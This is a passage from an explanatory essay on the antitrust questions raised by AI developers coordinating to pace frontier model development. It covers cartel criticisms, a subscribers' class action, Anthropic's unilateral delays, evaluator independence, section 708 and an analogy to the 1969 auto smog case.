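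Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) offered an economic explanation, which is that Anthropic accepts evaluators voluntarily and then asks governments to impose them on its competitors, which would raise their costs. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reported that Anthropic was paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, which would be 1 per cent of revenue for a company with $20 billion in annual sales but 20 per cent for one with $1 billion.

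This is a serious objection to imposing the same evaluators on every developer. It would matter less if the rule applied only to companies training the most capable models, because they need large budgets anyway. It also concerns regulation more than a pacing agreement, since developers could agree to slow down without raising anyone's costs. A law requiring evaluators would not have to limit how fast developers work.

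### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California, seeking to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development and that this reduces the value of a subscription (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

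The plaintiffs say that most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when the other three leaders publicly supported Amodei. They say it began with a July statement, apparently the employees' open letter, which acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, but they argue that the law forbids competitors to "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' similar argument that competition was too dangerous.

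It will be difficult to prove that an agreement exists. Three executives praised a proposal, but that may not amount to a promise to carry it out. The case would be much stronger with evidence that executives had privately agreed on which training runs to postpone. Amodei also wrote that some of the coordination would need government support, which suggests that he did not think the companies had already agreed to it.

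Damages would also be hard to prove. If ten million subscribers each lost $5 a month for six months because a better model arrived late, their loss would be $300 million, which treble damages would raise to $900 million. But to establish the $5, the plaintiffs would have to show which model they would otherwise have had, and when. The states and cities that sued the carmakers chose not to try to prove any specific delay. The AI subscribers sued only six days after the main alleged agreement, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released new frontier models, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

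The subscribers do have an advantage over the smog plaintiffs. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 1973 that breathing dirty air was not an injury to "business or property", but overpaying for a product is. If a pause made AI safer, subscribers could therefore claim damages for a model's delay, while the bystanders the pause protected would have no claim to offset theirs.

No ruling seems to have followed by early December 2026. By contrast, a headline on the Actualno page describes another lawsuit, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, meant to stop them from developing AI.

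### Anthropic slows down alone

In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company delayed this first main stage of building the model to strengthen its security and alignment. Anthropic also now waits 14 days after training a new model before using it for research on the next model's capabilities, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

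The six-week delay is some evidence that a company can slow down before its rivals do. But it was short, and Anthropic still had new products to sell, having released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 that month. Its shares rose 5 per cent on the day of the essay, but they had been trading for only about a week and had been volatile, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

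Anthropic's 14-day rule is better evidence of competitive pressure. Amodei wants a law that imposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days to prevent a model from developing its successor without human intervention. Anthropic therefore accepts, on its own, less than a quarter of the wait it would accept if everyone had to follow the rule. A company in a race would behave this way, although Anthropic describes its own rule as experimental and may lengthen it.

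Amodei wants legislation to include the waiting period, along with mandatory risk assessments, independent testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and powers for regulators to block models whose safeguards do not match their capabilities. In September he had called regulation the most effective way to pace development, because it covers companies that refuse to cooperate. If Congress passed such a law, developers would not need an antitrust exemption to follow it. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump could still veto a bill.

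### Checking that developers keep a promise

Developers would gain little from legal protection for a pact if they could not check whether others were keeping to it. The New Indian Express compares the problem with nuclear arms control. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests that countries could detect from a distance but allowed underground tests, which they could not detect that way. A data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions.

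Embedded evaluators could solve part of this problem because they work inside the company. But thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that developers have not given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. An evaluator with more access could reveal more to a rival, especially if it works for several developers, as in the common-auditor version of the pausing scheme.

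Critics also question the evaluators' independence. The American Conservative points out that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and investigated the Hugging Face attack, receives some of its money from Open Philanthropy. A co-founder of Open Philanthropy now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, who is Amodei's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The connection does not show that METR's findings are biased, but a company asked to stop work on a profitable model would have a reason to raise it. An auditor chosen by the government, or by developers jointly, would be harder to challenge on these grounds.

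Evaluators at American companies cannot check Chinese companies. The New Indian Express describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the leader in a race pauses while the laggard speeds up. In the model, greater fear of a catastrophe stops the laggard from speeding up, but cutting its chip supply does not. Amodei's plan relies partly on restricting China's access to advanced chips.

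### Could section 708 cover a pause?

Section 708 is the main existing route to an antitrust defence for an agreement to slow down, since the 1984 Act excludes limits on marketing. Companies could not start the process themselves, because the President or his delegate would first have to find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence. The risk of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure could plausibly qualify. The obstacle in 2026 is more political than legal, because Trump has called the more extreme fears about AI a hoax.

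If an official did make the finding, the Attorney General's test would probably be the hardest legal condition to meet. He would have to conclude that the companies could not reasonably achieve the same purpose without an agreement, or with a less anticompetitive one. Opponents could argue that each developer can admit evaluators, delay its own models and share tests without promising the others anything, and Anthropic's six-week delay would support that argument. Supporters could point out that Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, while it wants 60 to 90 days for everyone.

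The Attorney General would be more likely to approve a narrow agreement than a general slowdown. If developers proposed to wait 60 days before using any new model to design its successor, but remained free to sell the model and set their own research budgets, they could connect the restriction to a specific danger. A limit on all training would also restrict models that posed no such danger, so the Attorney General would have more reason to refuse it.

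Section 708 would also require officials to attend the companies' meetings, whereas Amodei's proposal would not need the government to take part. The officials' presence could reassure critics who fear a cartel, but only if they understood the technology well enough to recognise an unnecessary delay.

Section 708 may also be too slow. The medical supplies agreement of 2020 took effect 143 days after Trump's order. The same delay would use up about 40% to 80% of the six to twelve months in Amodei's warning, even if the government began at once.

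Even with the defence, subscribers might still bring claims under state consumer protection laws. The defence also does not apply to European competition law. The European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen for limiting technical development, and it could investigate a similar agreement between American developers that sell their models in Europe.

### Two readings of the smog case

Commentators in 2026 have seldom mentioned the smog case by name, but their arguments imply two readings of it. Il Foglio, The American Conservative and the subscribers' lawyers suspect, as the Justice Department did in 1969, that companies will use safety cooperation to agree on delay. The case for pacing, including Amodei's argument for more time, depends on distinguishing between slowing a hazardous product and slowing its safety device. Felstead comes close to this distinction when he suggests that a court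 might be more lenient towards monitored pauses triggered by tests, because the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders.

The first reading assumes that companies profit from delay. The carmakers did, because waiting saved them money and lost them few sales, and AI developers might too. Suppose two developers each plan to spend $5 billion on a new model that would only win customers from the other. If both models succeed, neither company gains customers overall. Agreeing not to build them would save each company $5 billion and leave their subscribers with older models. But if each model would bring in $12 billion from new customers, the same agreement would cost each company $7 billion in profit.

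The terms of an agreement would help distinguish these cases. A pact that capped spending on training, with no safety test to lift the cap, would look like an attempt to save money, while one that let each developer release its model once it passed a test would save them much less, because they would still pay for the model. Public discussion is a weaker safeguard. Amodei made his proposals openly and asked for legal permission, but the carmakers had also announced their joint programme while keeping their policy on launch dates private.

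The second reading is right that the two cases differ in who is hurt by waiting. People kept buying and driving cars without the devices while the carmakers delayed, but nobody outside a developer can misuse a model that it holds back. Chrysler and the outside device makers helped the public when they refused to wait for the other carmakers, whereas a developer that broke a justified pause would expose the public to the danger.

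However, an AI model can be both the hazard and the safety device. A new model may be better at finding software flaws, or less likely to help with an attack, than the one it would replace. Developers that held it back would then keep a less safe product on sale, as the carmakers did. Amodei calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into building AI well, which suggests that safety researchers could make progress without newer ones. But that would not show which model is safer for the public to use.

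A pause could also slow safety work if developers agreed on how much each would do. The German carmakers broke the law by signalling that none would clean exhaust better than the rules required. AI developers would limit safety work in a similar way if they promised to meet a common safety standard and no more, or if everyone had to wait for the slowest developer before resuming.

Even if the second reading is right, it gives developers little help in court. Under the Supreme Court's 1978 decision, judges consider how an agreement affects competition, not its other benefits to the public. By that test a pause could look worse than the smog programme, because the developers would be limiting the supply of their main product, while the carmakers kept selling as many cars as they could.
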